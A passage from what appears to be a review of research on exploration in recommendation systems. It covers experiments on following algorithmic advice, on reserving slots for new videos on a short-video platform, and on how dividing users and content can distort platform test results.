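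Drivers face the same temptation when an app steers them away from a fast road. In Lu's experiment, a fixed charge for using the shared resource worked better than advice. The charge reduced the average number of users from 2 to 1.38 when the alternative was bad, and raised welfare overall. Like Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment, Lu's was about allocating places, and no one's choice produced information for later participants.

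### People prefer advice that does not keep changing

In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) tested advice in a task where people did have to explore. Six hundred participants in Britain chose repeatedly among ten options with random payoffs, first alone and then, in most cases, with suggestions from a learning algorithm. The algorithm favoured exploration, exploitation or a balance of the two, depending on the group. It based each suggestion on the results of the participant's own choices.

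All three versions of the algorithm improved people's choices, but participants were more willing to follow one that explored less than they did. An algorithm that explored as much as the participant had no such advantage. Bao and colleagues suggest that people took consistent advice as a sign of expertise, while an algorithm that explores keeps suggesting different options.

In this task, exploration helped the same person in later rounds, so participants had a selfish reason to accept it. People might be even more reluctant when the benefit goes to strangers. But someone who asks for advice only once can't see it change. The preference for steady advice is therefore more of a problem for services with regular users, such as navigation apps, than for a site that people use to book one hotel.

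### Does exploration pay on a real platform?

Platforms find the value of exploration hard to measure because the information it produces is a public good. In an ordinary test, a platform shows some users more untested videos and compares those users with everyone else. But if they discover a good video, the platform can recommend it to the comparison group too. Because both groups then benefit, the difference between them reflects the drawbacks of exploration but leaves out much of its benefit.

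Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the videos. They ran their tests on a short-video service with billions of users. In one group, the usual system filled every slot with the videos it predicted users would like. In the other, the service reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few viewers.

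A video was no longer eligible for the reserved slots once it had received a set number of positive reactions. Su and colleagues counted only later reactions, so a video could not score well just because the service was still promoting it. The group with reserved slots had 58.5% more videos that went on to get over 1,000 positive reactions within a week. Over three months, it had about 50% more videos that passed 10,000 reactions, and similar increases at one million and ten million. The usual system had therefore failed to find many potential hits. The gap also widened over time, because creators in the group with reserved slots produced more videos that found an audience.

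To find out whether users benefit from a larger selection, Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week test in which they hid randomly chosen videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and with the share of videos hidden. This suggests that discovering more good videos would make users more satisfied, but the evidence is indirect because removing videos at random is not the reverse of discovering new ones. Su and colleagues also note that the benefit of a larger selection may level off.

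Su and colleagues also tested a ranking system based on Thompson sampling for six weeks. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were, and the number of satisfied daily users increased. Both groups in this test could see the same videos, so the extra satisfaction was among the users who received more uncertain recommendations, and exploration may not have made them worse off. They think these users discovered new interests, and that people on this service like fresh videos anyway.

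More exploration isn't always better, however. Wang and colleagues built a system to find suitable users for new videos. It withholds a video from anyone whose predicted chance of liking it is well below the video's average. In a live test, the system showed users exploratory videos 20% less often, but the number of videos the service could recommend grew by 10% because the system chose viewers better.

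These studies show that a platform can gain from exploring when each trial is only a minor inconvenience to users. They provide little evidence about whether people would follow advice to explore, because the service plays videos without waiting for users to choose them, and an unwanted video takes up only a few seconds.

Dividing up both users and videos can itself distort the results. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in which every group had the same recommendation system and only the selection of creators differed. Users who could see content from 10% of creators instead of 70% spent 12.3% less time watching exploratory content. This supports Su and colleagues' finding that a smaller selection makes a service less attractive. It also means that Su and colleagues' other percentages may not apply to the whole platform.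 Their comparison is fair because both groups had a reduced selection, but reserved slots might have a larger or smaller effect when users can see everything.
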